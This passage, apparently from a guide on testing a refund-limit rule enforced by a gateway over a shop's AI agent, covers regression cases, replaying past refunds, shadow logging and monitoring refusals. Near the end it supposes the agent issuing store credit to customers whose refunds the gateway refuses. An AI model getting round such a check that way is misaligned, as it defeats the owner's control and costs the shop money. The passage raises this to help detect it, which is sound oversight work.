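The late refund for the coffee grinder led to the rule that blocked the kettle request. An engineer found the trace using the identifier saved with the judge's low score, then saved the case as a test. The test uses a fixed order and date so that it will give the same result next year.

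The shop also needs test cases near the limit, such as requests on days 30 and 31. A rule can refuse the grinder refund on day 41 and still have the limit wrong by a day. Amazon's sample rule for refunds of "$500 or less" has a similar error and would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

If no rule settles a dispute, such as the one about a scratched lid, the engineer would add the case only to the test set and the judge's criteria.

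Before enforcing the rule, the shop should find out how many valid refunds it would block. Suppose it tests the rule on last month's 1,200 refunds. The first version, which counts 30 days from purchase, would have refused 60 of them. Staff read all 60 and decide that 18 were valid. In 11 cases the parcel had arrived late, and in the other seven the product was faulty. Those 18 mistakes are only 1.5% of all refunds, but 30% of the rule's refusals.

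The second version counts from delivery and sends faulty products to staff. It still refuses the grinder refund, because the grinder arrived two days after the customer bought it.

A replay can't test the second version if the old records contain no delivery dates. In that case, the shop can have the gateway record the new rule's decisions for a week without enforcing them. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. To learn that, the shop has to enforce the rule, perhaps for a small share of customers at first.

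After that, the owner should check how many refusals staff overturn. That count misses customers who gave up without complaining, so staff should also read a random sample of refusals. The owner should also compare the agent's other actions before and after the change. An agent that can issue store credit may start giving it to customers whose refunds the gateway refuses, and the shop would still lose much of the money.

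A month with no refusals could mean that no customer asked late or that the rule never loaded. The owner can find out which by running the saved grinder case through the live gateway as a test order.
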